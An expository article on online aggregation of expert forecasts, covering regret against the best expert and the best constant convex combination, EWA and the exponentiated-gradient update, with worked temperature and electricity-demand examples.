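# Online aggregation of expert forecasts and the best constant convex combination: algorithms, benchmark and worst-case guarantees

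## How are expert forecasts combined one round at a time?

Online aggregation of expert forecasts combines several forecasts of the same quantity into one and revises the combination after each outcome. It belongs to a branch of learning theory called prediction with expert advice, where an expert is any source of forecasts, such as a weather model, a statistical regression, an economist or an institution. In each round, the method takes the experts' forecasts as given, issues their weighted average, and adjusts the weights once the outcome is known. "Online" refers to this round-by-round revision, as opposed to fitting the weights once on past data and then keeping them fixed.

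Combining forecasts is useful when there are several good models and none is clearly the best. At the French weather service, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, combine the raw output of several numerical weather models with statistically corrected versions of it. Gaillard (2015), in *Contributions à l'agrégation séquentielle robuste d'experts*, a thesis prepared with the electricity company EDF, combines forecasts of electricity demand, and *From Many Models, One* (2025) sets up the problem for macroeconomic series.

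The theory took its present form around 1990. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, combined a pool of yes/no predictors by a weighted vote and cut the weight of those that voted wrongly. The first versions of this work date from 1989 and the journal article from 1994. Vovk (1990), in *Aggregating strategies*, generalised both this voting scheme and the Bayesian rule. His method's total loss is not much larger than that of any strategy in the pool, for any sequence of outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, derived precise bounds on the difference between the forecaster's loss and the best expert's. The standard reference is still the textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, in which they trace many of the basic ideas to work on repeated decisions by Blackwell, Hannan and Robbins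 in the 1950s.

### The order of events in a round

Let there be $N$ experts, indexed by $i$, and $T$ rounds, indexed by $t$. A round may be an hour, a day or a quarter. Pfitzner and colleagues run a separate sequence of rounds for each weather station and each lead time, meaning the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it refers to. Within a round the order is fixed:

1. Each expert $i$ issues a forecast $x_{i,t}$.
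2. The algorithm sets a weight $w_{i,t}$ for each expert. It may use the outcomes of rounds $1$ to $t-1$ and all forecasts issued so far, including today's, but not today's outcome.
3. It issues the combined forecast $\hat y_t = \sum_{i=1}^N w_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$.
4. The outcome $y_t$ appears.
5. The combined forecast and every expert's forecast each incur a loss, a number that measures how bad the forecast was.
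6. The algorithm computes the weights $w_{i,t+1}$ for the next round, raising those of experts that did well and lowering those of experts that did badly.

The weights are convex weights: none is negative and they sum to one. The set of all such weight vectors is the simplex,

$$\Delta = \Big\{ q \in \mathbb{R}^N : q_i \ge 0 \text{ for all } i,\ \sum_{i=1}^N q_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

With three experts, the simplex is a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one expert, and the centre is the uniform average, with weight $1/3$ on each. Pfitzner and colleagues give two practical reasons for the restriction. Human forecasters can read the weights easily, and the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest expert forecasts. The second property is also a limitation, because if every expert forecasts too high a temperature, the combined forecast must be too high as well.

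Suppose experts A, B and C forecast tomorrow's noon temperature as 18, 21 and 25 °C, and their current weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combined forecast is $0.5\cdot 18 + 0.3\cdot 21 + 0.2\cdot 25 = 20.3$. The actual temperature at noon is 20. Under squared error, A's loss is 4, B's is 1, C's is 25, and the combination's is 0.09. One common rule for updating the weights, the exponentially weighted average, multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$ and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights react to losses. With $\eta = 0.05$, the new weights are about 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. C's five-degree error reduces its weight by more than half. A still has the largest weight, although B's forecast was more accurate, because A started the round with more weight.

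### Loss functions

Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the loss of forecast $x$ when the outcome is $y$. The property that most of the theory relies on is convexity in the forecast: for any two forecasts $x$ and $x'$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ell(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x',\,y) \le \lambda\,\ell(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(x',y).$$

For $N$ forecasts, this means the loss of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the losses. In the temperature example, the weighted average of the losses is $0.5\cdot 4 + 0.3\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 25 = 7.3$, while the loss of the combined forecast is 0.09. The gap is unusually wide because the experts missed on opposite sides and their errors mostly cancelled.

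For a single-number forecast the usual choice is the squared loss,

$$\ell(x,y) = (x-y)^2.$$

When $x$ is the probability of a yes/no event and $y$ is 1 or 0, the same formula is the Brier score.

The log loss applies to forecasts that state a probability, or a probability density $p$, for each possible outcome:

$$\ell(p,y) = -\ln p(y).$$

Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability has a loss of about 0.11 if it happens and 2.30 if it does not. The loss is infinite if the forecaster gives probability zero to an event that then happens, so one such forecast makes the forecaster's total loss infinite.

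The third loss, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS, handles a whole distribution over a numerical quantity such as temperature. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. The step is what a perfect forecast would have looked like, and the score adds up the squared distance from it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the CRPS as a Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $z$", integrated over all $z$, and give an equivalent form,

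$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

with $X$ and $X'$ drawn independently from the forecast. The first term is the average miss and the second gives credit for spread. Take a forecast that puts probability one third on each of 18, 21 and 25 °C, with an outcome of 20. The average miss is 2.67, half the average distance between two draws is 1.56, and the score is 1.11 degrees. A forecast that puts all its probability on one value has no spread, and its CRPS is simply the absolute error.

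The Brier score, the log loss and the CRPS are all strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected loss only by stating the probabilities they really believe. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that these scores still rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The choice of score therefore matters in practice. The public forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus, another such platform, uses the log loss, while the CRPS is the most popular score in meteorology for continuous quantities.

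The steps of a round are almost the same when experts forecast distributions instead of numbers. In *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, V'yugin and Trunov (2021) describe this round, with a distribution function from each expert and one from the learner, and test it on electricity consumption. The simplest combination is again a weighted average, $\hat F_t = \sum_i w_{i,t} F_{i,t}$, but some algorithms, including theirs, combine the distributions with a non-linear formula.

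### Cumulative loss and regret

A single notation covers every benchmark. For any fixed weight vector $q$ in the simplex, let

$$\ell_t(q) = \ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N q_i\,x_{i,t},\; y_t\Big)$$

be the loss those weights would have produced in round $t$. The algorithm's cumulative loss is $L_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(w_t)$, with weights that change from round to round. The cumulative loss of the constant weights $q$ is $L_T(q) = \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(q)$. Regret is the difference,

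$$R_T(q) = L_T - L_T(q).$$

Write $\delta_i$ for the vector that puts all its weight on expert $i$, and $u = (1/N,\dots,1/N)$ for uniform weights. Then:

- regret against the best expert is $L_T - \min_i L_T(\delta_i)$;
- regret against the uniform average is $L_T - L_T(u)$;
- regret against the oracle combination is $L_T - \min_{q\in\Delta} L_T(q)$.

A forecaster can use the uniform average from the first day but can identify the best expert or the best constant weights only once the record is complete, which is why Pfitzner and colleagues call such a benchmark an oracle. The simplex contains every $\delta_i$ and $u$, so the oracle combination's total loss never exceeds that of either of the other two benchmarks, and regret against it is the hardest of the three to keep small.

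A second day extends the example. A, B and C forecast 16, 14 and 19 °C, and the outcome is 17.

| | Day 1 forecast | Day 1 loss | Day 2 forecast | Day 2 loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 18 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| Expert B | 21 | 1 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Expert C | 25 | 25 | 19 | 4 | 29 |
| Algorithm | 20.3 | 0.09 | 15.47 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Uniform average | 21.33 | 1.78 | 16.33 | 0.44 | 2.22 |
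| Oracle combination | 20.05 | 0.00 | 16.88 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Regret against the best expert, A, is $2.43 - 5 = -2.57$, which is negative because the algorithm's loss is lower than A's. Regret against the uniform average is 0.21, because the update on day 1 moved weight towards B just before B's bad day. The oracle combination puts a weight of about 0.71 on A, 0 on B and 0.29 on C, and regret against it is 2.41. C is by far the worst expert on its own, but it gets a substantial weight because its errors offset A's. Two days are far too few to judge the algorithm.

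### What "worst case" means

The theory of expert advice does not assume a probability model, whereas classical statistics would treat the outcomes as draws from a stable random process. A worst-case bound on regret holds for every sequence of outcomes and expert forecasts within stated ranges, including sequences unlike any in the historical record.

A convenient way to think about "every sequence" is to imagine a hostile opponent choosing the data. Koolen (2026), in the lecture course *Machine Learning Theory 2026*, treats making no assumptions about the data as equivalent to letting an evil opponent control them. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues write the problem as a game. In each round, the adversary sets the experts' forecasts, the forecaster makes a prediction, and the adversary sees it and then picks the outcome. The forecaster tries to keep the regret low, while the adversary tries to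 raise it.

Pfitzner and colleagues rightly call the adversarial setting too pessimistic for temperature, because the atmosphere "does not care about our predictions". But a bound that holds against a malicious opponent also holds through a heat wave, a recession or an unannounced change to one of the models, and nobody has to foresee which of these will come. In some settings, outcomes do respond to forecasts. In Koolen's example, a clothing firm learns from its data that flower-print shirts will sell in spring and mass-produces them, but the following spring hardly anyone wants one because the firm's own production has changed consumers' tastes. Regret only partly covers such a case, because it scores the benchmark on the outcomes that occurred, not on those that would have followed if the firm had published different forecasts.

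The experts are also black boxes about which we assume nothing. They may be biased or near-copies of one another, and their builders may replace the underlying models without notice.

Most of the theory requires a bounded range. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between $a$ and $b$, the squared loss never exceeds $(b-a)^2$, which is 8,100 for temperatures between −40 and 50 °C. Without a cap, the loss from one absurd round could exceed the total from all earlier rounds. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026) assume a known interval of this kind in *AdaWeather*, a system for combining probabilistic temperature forecasts over India. They argue that the assumption is realistic for temperature and essential to their bounds. The log loss has no such cap, but its shape allows guarantees without one.

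### Why regret can be guaranteed and total loss cannot

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the example of predicting each day whether it will rain. The forecaster states a probability $p$ of rain, and the loss is $|p-y|$, where $y=1$ if it rains and $y=0$ if it doesn't. An adversary who sees $p$ first can make it rain whenever $p$ is at most one half and keep the day dry otherwise. The loss is then at least one half every day and at least $T/2$ after $T$ days. No method can guarantee a lower total loss than stating 50% every day, so a guarantee about total loss is not very useful.

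But the same adversary must also increase the experts' losses. By convexity, the combined forecast's loss in any round is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses, so when the combination does badly, the experts carrying the weight do at least as badly on average, and they then lose weight. Regret can keep growing only if some other expert does persistently better, but this shifts weight towards that expert.

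The simplest example is the Halving Algorithm, an older scheme from which Littlestone and Warmuth start. Experts answer yes or no, and one of them, unknown to the forecaster, is never wrong. The forecaster follows the majority of the experts who have not yet made a mistake. Each time the forecaster is wrong, at least half of those experts were wrong too, and the algorithm drops them. With $N$ experts, the forecaster therefore makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, however long the sequence runs. For 1,000 experts, that means at most nine. When no expert is perfect, the algorithm eventually drops every expert, so Littlestone and Warmuth shrink the weight of a mistaken expert by a constant factor instead of setting it to zero.

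Yes/no forecasts are not enough in general, though. Suppose one expert always predicts rain and another never does. If the forecaster must also answer yes or no, an adversary can make it wrong on all $T$ days. The better expert is wrong on at most half of them, so the regret is at least $T/2$. Allowing intermediate forecasts such as 0.5 and scoring them with a convex loss avoids this problem, which is why the protocol averages the experts' forecasts instead of picking one expert each day.

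When every loss lies between 0 and some number $M$, even an algorithm that learns nothing has regret of at most $MT$, so a regret bound is useful only if it grows more slowly than $T$. The target is therefore $R_T \le o(T)$, which means that the average regret $R_T/T$ is at most a quantity that tends to zero. For example, if the bound is $c\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $c$, the average regret is at most $c/\sqrt{T}$. This bound falls from $c/10$ after 100 rounds to $c/100$ after 10,000, even though the bound on total regret rises from $10c$ to $100c$.

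Gaillard splits the algorithm's total loss into the benchmark's loss and the regret, and compares these to approximation error and estimation error in statistics. A worst-case bound controls only the regret. If every expert is poor, the benchmark's loss may be large, and an algorithm with low regret will then forecast poorly too. A forecaster can reduce the benchmark's loss by adding better experts, or by measuring regret against a richer set of strategies than the single experts, but has to check how much regret each change adds.

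## Why compare with the best constant convex combination?

The obvious richer set is the whole simplex, which contains every way of choosing the weights once and keeping them for all $T$ rounds. The oracle combination is the member of this set with the smallest total loss:

$$q^* \in \arg\min_{q\in\Delta} L_T(q) = \arg\min_{q\in\Delta} \sum_{t=1}^T \ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N q_i\,x_{i,t},\;y_t\Big).$$

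A minimum exists whenever the loss is continuous, because the simplex is closed and bounded. The minimising weights need not be unique. For example, if two experts always issue the same forecast, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the combined forecast. Under squared loss, all minimising weight vectors produce the same combined forecasts.

The simplex contains each individual expert and the uniform average, so the oracle combination is never worse than any of them, whatever the data. *CRPS Learning* (2021), a paper on combining probability forecasts, adds that the best linear combination, whose weights may be negative and need not sum to one, is never worse than the best convex one. It also warns that competing with these stricter benchmarks can mean slower convergence.

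### Computing the weights

For squared loss, put the forecasts in a matrix $X$ with one row per round and one column per expert, and the outcomes in a vector $y$. Then

$$L_T(q) = \|y - Xq\|^2 = q^\top X^\top X\,q - 2\,y^\top X q + y^\top y.$$

This is a quadratic function of the weights and the constraints are linear, so standard quadratic programming software can find the minimum. The problem is equivalent to a least-squares regression of the outcomes on the forecasts, with no intercept and with non-negative coefficients that sum to one.

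The R package opera, which Gaillard developed during his thesis work, includes a function that computes the best constant convex combination. For square loss with no missing forecasts, its source file, *R/bestConvex.R* (2021), passes $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ to a quadratic-programming solver and constrains the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. For other losses, or when some forecasts are missing, the code runs a general numerical optimiser from random starting weights, which gives only an approximate answer.

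### Mixing forecasts is different from mixing losses

The oracle combination averages the forecasts first and then measures the loss. If we instead measured each expert's loss first and chose the weights to minimise the weighted average $\sum_i q_i L_T(\delta_i)$, we would only identify the best expert. This average cannot be smaller than the smallest of the $N$ fixed losses, so we minimise it by putting all the weight on the expert with that loss.

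Averaging the experts' forecasts can give a much smaller loss than averaging their losses. In a simple example, the outcome is 0 in every round, expert A always forecasts 1, and expert B always forecasts −2. Under squared loss, A loses 1 per round and B loses 4. With weight $q$ on A and $1-q$ on B, the combined forecast is $q - 2(1-q) = 3q-2$, so its loss is $(3q-2)^2$, which is zero at $q = 2/3$. The weighted average of the two experts' losses is $q + 4(1-q) = 4-3q$, which is smallest at $q=1$, where it equals 1.

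| Weights on A and B | Combined forecast | Weighted loss of the experts | Weighted spread | Loss of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

After 100 rounds, the total losses are 100 for A, 400 for B, 25 for the uniform average and 0 for the oracle combination. A forecaster measured only against the best expert could lose 100 and have no regret. An algorithm that ranks experts only by their own losses will move towards A here, so competing with the oracle combination requires a different kind of update.

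The spread column explains the result. For any convex weights $w_i$ and combined forecast $\hat y = \sum_i w_i x_i$,

$$(\hat y - y)^2 = \sum_i w_i (x_i - y)^2 - \sum_i w_i (x_i - \hat y)^2.$$

The squared error of the mixture equals the weighted mean of the experts' squared errors minus the weighted variance of their forecasts. If $e_i = x_i - y$ is the error of expert $i$, the weighted mean of the errors is $\hat y - y$. Their weighted variance is the weighted mean of their squares minus the square of their weighted mean, and rearranging gives the identity.

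Krogh and Vedelsby derived a version of this for ensembles of neural networks in the mid-1990s and concluded that, for a given level of individual accuracy, "We want the networks to disagree!" The condition on accuracy matters. If B forecast −20 instead of −2, the experts would disagree more, but the uniform average would be −9.5 and its loss 90.25, compared with 1 for A alone. The spread would grow to 110.25, but the weighted error would grow by more, to 200.5. The loss would return to zero only if the weights changed to 20/21 for A and 1/21 for B.

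The same structure holds for whole distributions scored by the CRPS. Dhanuka and colleagues show that when the forecaster averages the experts' distribution functions with constant weights $q$, the total loss is

$$L_T(q) = \sum_i q_i A_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} q_i q_j B_{ij},$$

where $A_i$ is the total CRPS of expert $i$ and $B_{ij}$ adds up, over all rounds, the integrated squared distance between the distribution functions of experts $i$ and $j$. The first sum is the weighted loss of the experts and the second is the credit for their disagreement. Since this is again quadratic in the weights, the oracle combination for the CRPS is also the solution of a quadratic programme.

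### When does a poor expert earn weight?

Start from any combination, with error $e_t$ in round $t$, and shift a small amount of weight to expert $k$, whose errors are $e_{k,t}$. Differentiating the total squared loss shows that a small enough shift lowers it exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^T e_t\,e_{k,t} < \sum_{t=1}^T e_t^2.$$

Whether an expert meets this condition depends on how far its errors move together with those of the existing combination, not on its own total loss. Suppose all the weight in the example starts on A. The product of the two experts' errors is −2 in every round and A's squared error is 1, so moving some weight to B reduces the loss even though B's squared loss is four times A's. At the oracle combination, no expert meets the condition.

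Real data show the same effect. In the course slides *Projet Machine Learning pour la Prévision*, Goude uses opera to combine six forecasts of electricity demand from about 3,000 Irish households. Four of the experts are statistical or machine-learning models that use the calendar, the temperature and past demand: a generalised additive model (a regression built from smooth curves), a tree with a linear regression in each branch, a random forest and a boosted set of trees. The fifth is a time-series model of demand alone, and the sixth, called persistence, repeats the demand of a week earlier. The slides report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared loss, over 117 observations.

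| | RMSE | Weight in the oracle combination |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised additive model | 169 | 0.61 |
| Tree with linear regressions | 177 | 0.219 |
| Random forest | 184 | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 190 | 0 |
| Time-series model | 210 | 0 |
| Persistence | 221 | 0.171 |
| Uniform average | 174 | |
| Oracle combination | 161 | |

Persistence receives 17% of the weight although it is the worst of the six experts, while the random forest, the third best, receives none. By the condition above, the random forest's errors must be too strongly correlated with those of the oracle combination for it to improve the combination. That is plausible, since it uses much the same information as the two other models that receive weight, whereas persistence ignores the temperature and the calendar. The gain from choosing the weights well is moderate. The oracle combination's RMSE is about 5% below the best expert's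 and 7% below the uniform average's, or 9% and 14% in squared loss.

The introductory example in the R Project's *opera vignette* gives a smaller gain. It combines three forecasts of weekly electricity load in France over 112 weeks. The RMSE is 1,480 for the best expert, 1,560 for the uniform average and 1,440 for the oracle combination, which puts 72% of its weight on a single model. By average percentage error, however, the uniform average (1.98%) beats the expert with the lowest RMSE (2.02%). The ranking of the benchmarks is certain only for the loss that the oracle minimises, so a forecaster who cares about percentage errors should compute the oracle for that loss.

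### Limits of the benchmark

The oracle combination needs every outcome in advance, as Gaillard's manual page *Compute oracle predictions* notes. The minimisation fits $N-1$ free weights to the same outcomes used to evaluate them, as in a regression tested on its own training data, so on a short record the error looks better than it should. The Irish figure of 161 is an in-sample error of this kind, and the same weights would probably do somewhat worse on the next 117 observations. Part of an algorithm's regret on a short record may therefore come from noise that no forecaster could have anticipated.

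The benchmark can also be poor. If one expert always forecasts 1, another always forecasts 2 and the outcome is always 0, the best convex weights put all the weight on the first expert and lose 1 per round. Linear weights of 2 and −1 would give a perfect forecast, but they lie outside the simplex. Pfitzner and colleagues had this problem at Chamonix in the French Alps. For about ten days in mid-December, the weather models and their corrected versions were all too warm, so no convex combination of them could have matched the observed temperature. They therefore added low and high quantiles from an ensemble of forecasts as experts, so that the observed temperature would almost always fall inside the experts' range. An expert that forecasts the 10% quantile is too cold on most days, but it is useful when all the others are too warm. The overall improvement from the quantiles was small.

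The benchmark can be poor in finance too. In *Expert Aggregation for Financial Forecasting*, Remlinger, Alasseur and colleagues (2021) combine stock portfolios built from thirteen forecasting models. The target for the buying side is the portfolio of the 10% of stocks that turn out to perform best. The benchmark is the best fixed mixture of the thirteen portfolios, and they caution that it may be very different from the target if the experts are weak.

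Nor does the oracle combination mark the limit of what a forecaster can achieve. Let the outcome be 0 in each of $T$ rounds, with $T$ even. Expert A forecasts 0 in the first half of the record and 1 in the second half, while expert B does the reverse. Each is perfect for half the record. With constant weight $q$ on A, the total squared loss is

$$L_T(q) = \frac T2\big[(1-q)^2 + q^2\big] \ge \frac T4,$$

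with equality at $q=1/2$. Each expert alone loses $T/2$. Weights that switch from A to B at the halfway point lose nothing, so regret against the best constant combination can be as low as $-T/4$.

A forecaster can beat the best constant combination without hindsight. Suppose a rule copies whichever expert was more accurate in the previous round and averages the two when they are tied. It loses 0.25 in the first round, 1 in the first round after the switch, and nothing otherwise. Over 100 rounds its total loss is 1.25, while the best constant combination loses 25. But if A is perfect in odd rounds and B in even ones, the same rule picks the wrong expert in every round after the first and loses 99.25, while equal constant weights still lose only 25. A guarantee against the best constant combination protects a forecaster from such a large loss on both sequences.

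A similar but much weaker effect occurs with real data. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) reports two algorithms whose RMSE was 3% lower than that of the best constant convex weights. The learned weights did not converge and kept reacting to changes in the experts' performance. The comparison somewhat favors the algorithms, because their learning rates were also chosen in hindsight.

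The best weights for each separate round would be too demanding a benchmark. Gaillard explains that to keep regret low against every possible sequence of weights, a forecaster would in effect have to know the right weights before each outcome. Benchmarks with changing weights therefore need some limit on how much the weights may change. The simplest limit is to keep the weights constant, and even a constant combination can benefit from experts whose errors offset one another.

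### What happens when a forecaster adds an expert?

The algorithm's total loss is the oracle's loss plus the regret, and adding an expert can change both. By the error-minus-spread identity, the oracle's loss is small when the experts with positive weight are accurate or their errors offset one another.

Adding an expert can never raise the oracle's loss, because every old combination is still available with zero weight on the new expert. The loss falls exactly when the new expert satisfies the inequality for receiving weight, with the old oracle's errors as $e_t$. An exact copy of an existing expert therefore leaves the loss unchanged, while a fairly inaccurate expert with unusual errors may reduce it a lot.

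Adding an expert often increases regret. The algorithm has one more candidate to assess and starts with less weight on each of the useful ones, and the worst-case bounds grow with the number of experts $N$. The best constant convex combination is also harder to match once its loss has fallen. The addition lowers the algorithm's own loss only if the benchmark's loss falls by more than regret rises.

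Gaillard measured both effects on half-hourly French electricity demand, in work with Goude. They began with three quite different models and built 130 more experts from them in four ways:

- They refitted each model 20 times on randomly resampled days, a technique called bagging, which gave 60 experts.
- They trained 24 specialised experts by giving extra weight to particular conditions, such as warm or cold days.
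- They built one model on two time scales, with a medium-term forecast and a correction based on the last 30 days.
- They trained 45 experts to offset the errors of an existing one, in a variant of a technique called boosting.

The last method follows directly from the logic of the oracle combination. If an existing expert forecasts $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the new expert learns to predict $(y-\gamma x)/(1-\gamma)$, so that a mixture with weight $\gamma$ on the old expert and $1-\gamma$ on the new one would equal $y$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an old forecast of 98 and an outcome of 100, the new expert's training target is 102, which is as far above the outcome as the old forecast is below it.

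Gaillard and Goude then ran several aggregation algorithms on 244 days of test data, including ML-Poly, which uses a separate learning rate for each expert. The results below are RMSEs in megawatts, and differences under about 10 MW are not significant.

| Set of experts | Number of experts | Oracle combination | ML-Poly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three initial models | 3 | 629 | 626 |
| Initial models and bagged experts | 63 | 601 | 612 |
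| Initial models and specialised experts | 27 | 604 | 602 |
| Initial models and two-scale model | 4 | 596 | 605 |
| Initial models and boosted experts | 48 | 543 | 588 |
| All experts | 133 | 521 | 565 |

Adding 130 experts lowered the oracle combination's RMSE from 629 to 521, even though none of them was significantly better than the best initial expert, which had an RMSE of 744. A forecaster who looked only at the best expert would have seen no reason to build them. The single two-scale model lowered the oracle's error about as much as 60 bagged experts did, presumably because the bagged experts were similar to models already in the pool. The boosted experts, which were trained to offset errors, helped most.

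ML-Poly captured only part of this improvement. Squared losses, unlike RMSEs, can be split into the oracle's loss and the regret. Between the smallest and the largest set of experts, the oracle's average squared loss fell by about 124,000 MW², while average regret rose from slightly below zero to about 48,000 MW². ML-Poly's average squared loss therefore fell by about 73,000 MW², because the added regret from learning to weight 133 experts instead of three offset roughly two fifths of the oracle's improvement. Gaillard and Goude also added the experts one at a time, always choosing the one that helped the algorithm most on the test data. The best results came with between 15 and 90 experts. A well-chosen subset would have reduced ML-Poly's RMSE to about 545 MW, but finding that subset in advance is another learning problem.

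## How does an algorithm learn weights that match the benchmark?

The exponentially weighted average (EWA), the update used in the temperature example, competes well with the best expert but can do much worse than the oracle combination. This weakness disappears if the update replaces each expert's loss with a number that depends on the error of the combined forecast.

### The exponentially weighted average

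EWA starts from uniform weights, $w_{i,1}=1/N$, and after each round sets

$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{z_{i,t}}{z_{1,t}+\dots+z_{N,t}} \quad\text{with}\quad z_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,\exp\big(-\eta\,\ell_t(\delta_i)\big),$$

where $\ell_t(\delta_i)$ is expert $i$'s own loss in round $t$ and $\eta>0$ is the learning rate. Multiplying the factors from all past rounds shows that an expert's weight is proportional to $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is its total loss so far. With $\eta=0.1$, an expert that has lost 10 more than another has $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the other's weight, whatever the order in which the losses came. The forecaster needs to store only one running total per expert. Li, Yang and Zhou (2018), in *Online Learning*, a set of lecture notes, point out that the cost of an update is proportional to the number of experts.

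EWA approaches the uniform average as $\eta$ goes to zero and "follow the leader" as $\eta$ grows very large. Follow the leader puts all the weight on the expert with the smallest total loss so far, which an adversary can exploit. Suppose that expert A loses 0.5 in the first round and expert B loses nothing, and that afterwards the current leader always loses 1 and the other expert nothing. Follow the leader then loses 1 in every round after the first, while A and B each lose only about $T/2$ in total. A moderate learning rate avoids this by moving the weight gradually.

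Suppose the loss is convex in the forecast and always lies between 0 and $M$. After $T$ rounds, EWA's regret against the best expert satisfies

$$L_T - \min_i L_T(\delta_i) \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta M^2 T}{8}.$$

The learning rate $\eta = \frac1M\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and the bound becomes

$$M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With ten experts and losses between 0 and 1, this bound is 34 after 1,000 rounds and 107 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.034 to 0.011. The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so going from 10 experts to 100 raises it by just 41%.

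However, the guarantee compares the algorithm only with a single fixed expert, not with a mixture. The same is true of more recent statements of it, such as the one in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026).

In the earlier example, A always forecasts 1, B always forecasts −2 and the outcome is always 0, so the oracle combination, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, has zero loss. A's loss is 1 per round and B's is 4, so each update multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by $e^{3\eta}$, however good or bad the combined forecast was. With $\eta=0.1$, the weight on A rises from 0.5 to 0.574, 0.646 and 0.711. It passes 2/3 between the third and fourth rounds, when the combined forecast is nearly perfect, and keeps rising, to 0.997 by round 20. The combined forecast's loss tends to 1 per round, the same as A's.

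After 100 rounds, EWA has a total loss of 91.6. Its regret against A is −8.4, well below the bound of 26.9 for this learning rate and $M=4$. Its regret against the oracle combination is 91.6 after 100 rounds and 991.6 after 1,000, growing linearly in $T$ even though the best-expert guarantee holds throughout. A smaller learning rate only delays EWA's move towards A.

An expert's squared loss doesn't show whether its forecast was too high or too low. If B forecast 2 instead of −2, EWA would compute the same weights, even though B could no longer offset A's error and the best constant combination would give B no weight.

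### The gradient trick

The remedy is to judge each expert by the effect that more weight on it would have had on the combined forecast's loss. Let $\ell'(\hat y_t,y_t)$ be the slope of the loss at the combined forecast, meaning its derivative with respect to the forecast. The gradient trick replaces expert $i$'s own loss by the linear loss

$$g_{i,t} = \ell'(\hat y_t,y_t)\,x_{i,t},$$

and otherwise leaves EWA unchanged:

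$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta g_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta g_{j,t}}}.$$

The name refers to $g_{1,t},\dots,g_{N,t}$, which are the components of the gradient of $\ell_t$ at the current weights. For squared loss, $g_{i,t} = 2(\hat y_t-y_t)\,x_{i,t}$. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997) introduced the update as the exponentiated gradient algorithm in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, and both names are still used.

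The sign of $\hat y_t-y_t$ determines the direction in which weight moves between experts. If the combined forecast was too high, experts with high forecasts have the largest linear losses and lose weight to those with low forecasts. If it was too low, weight moves the other way. If it was exactly right, every linear loss is zero and the weights do not change. The size of the shift depends on the error of the combined forecast and on how far apart the experts' forecasts were.

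Take the first day of the temperature example again, when the combined forecast was 20.3 °C and the temperature was 20. The slope is $2\cdot 0.3 = 0.6$, and the linear losses of A, B and C are 10.8, 12.6 and 15.0. With $\eta=0.05$, the two updates give:

| | Forecast | Old weight | New weight, EWA | New weight, gradient trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 18 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Expert B | 21 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
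| Expert C | 25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

EWA penalises C for its own large error, whereas the gradient trick barely changes the weights, because the combination missed by only 0.3 degrees. It even takes a little weight from B, the most accurate expert, because B's forecast and the combination's were both too warm.

On the example with A at 1 and B at −2, the gradient trick matches EWA in the first round but shifts the weights less in the second. In the first round the combined forecast is −0.5, so the slope is −1 and the linear losses are −1 for A and 2 for B. With $\eta=0.1$, the ratio of the weights changes by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, as it does under EWA. In the second round the combined forecast is −0.277 and the slope is −0.553, so the ratio changes by a factor of only $e^{0.166}$.

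| Round | Weight on A, EWA | Loss, EWA | Weight on A, gradient trick | Loss, gradient trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.574 | 0.077 | 0.574 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.004 | 0.614 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.711 | 0.018 | 0.636 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.093 | 0.649 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.000 |
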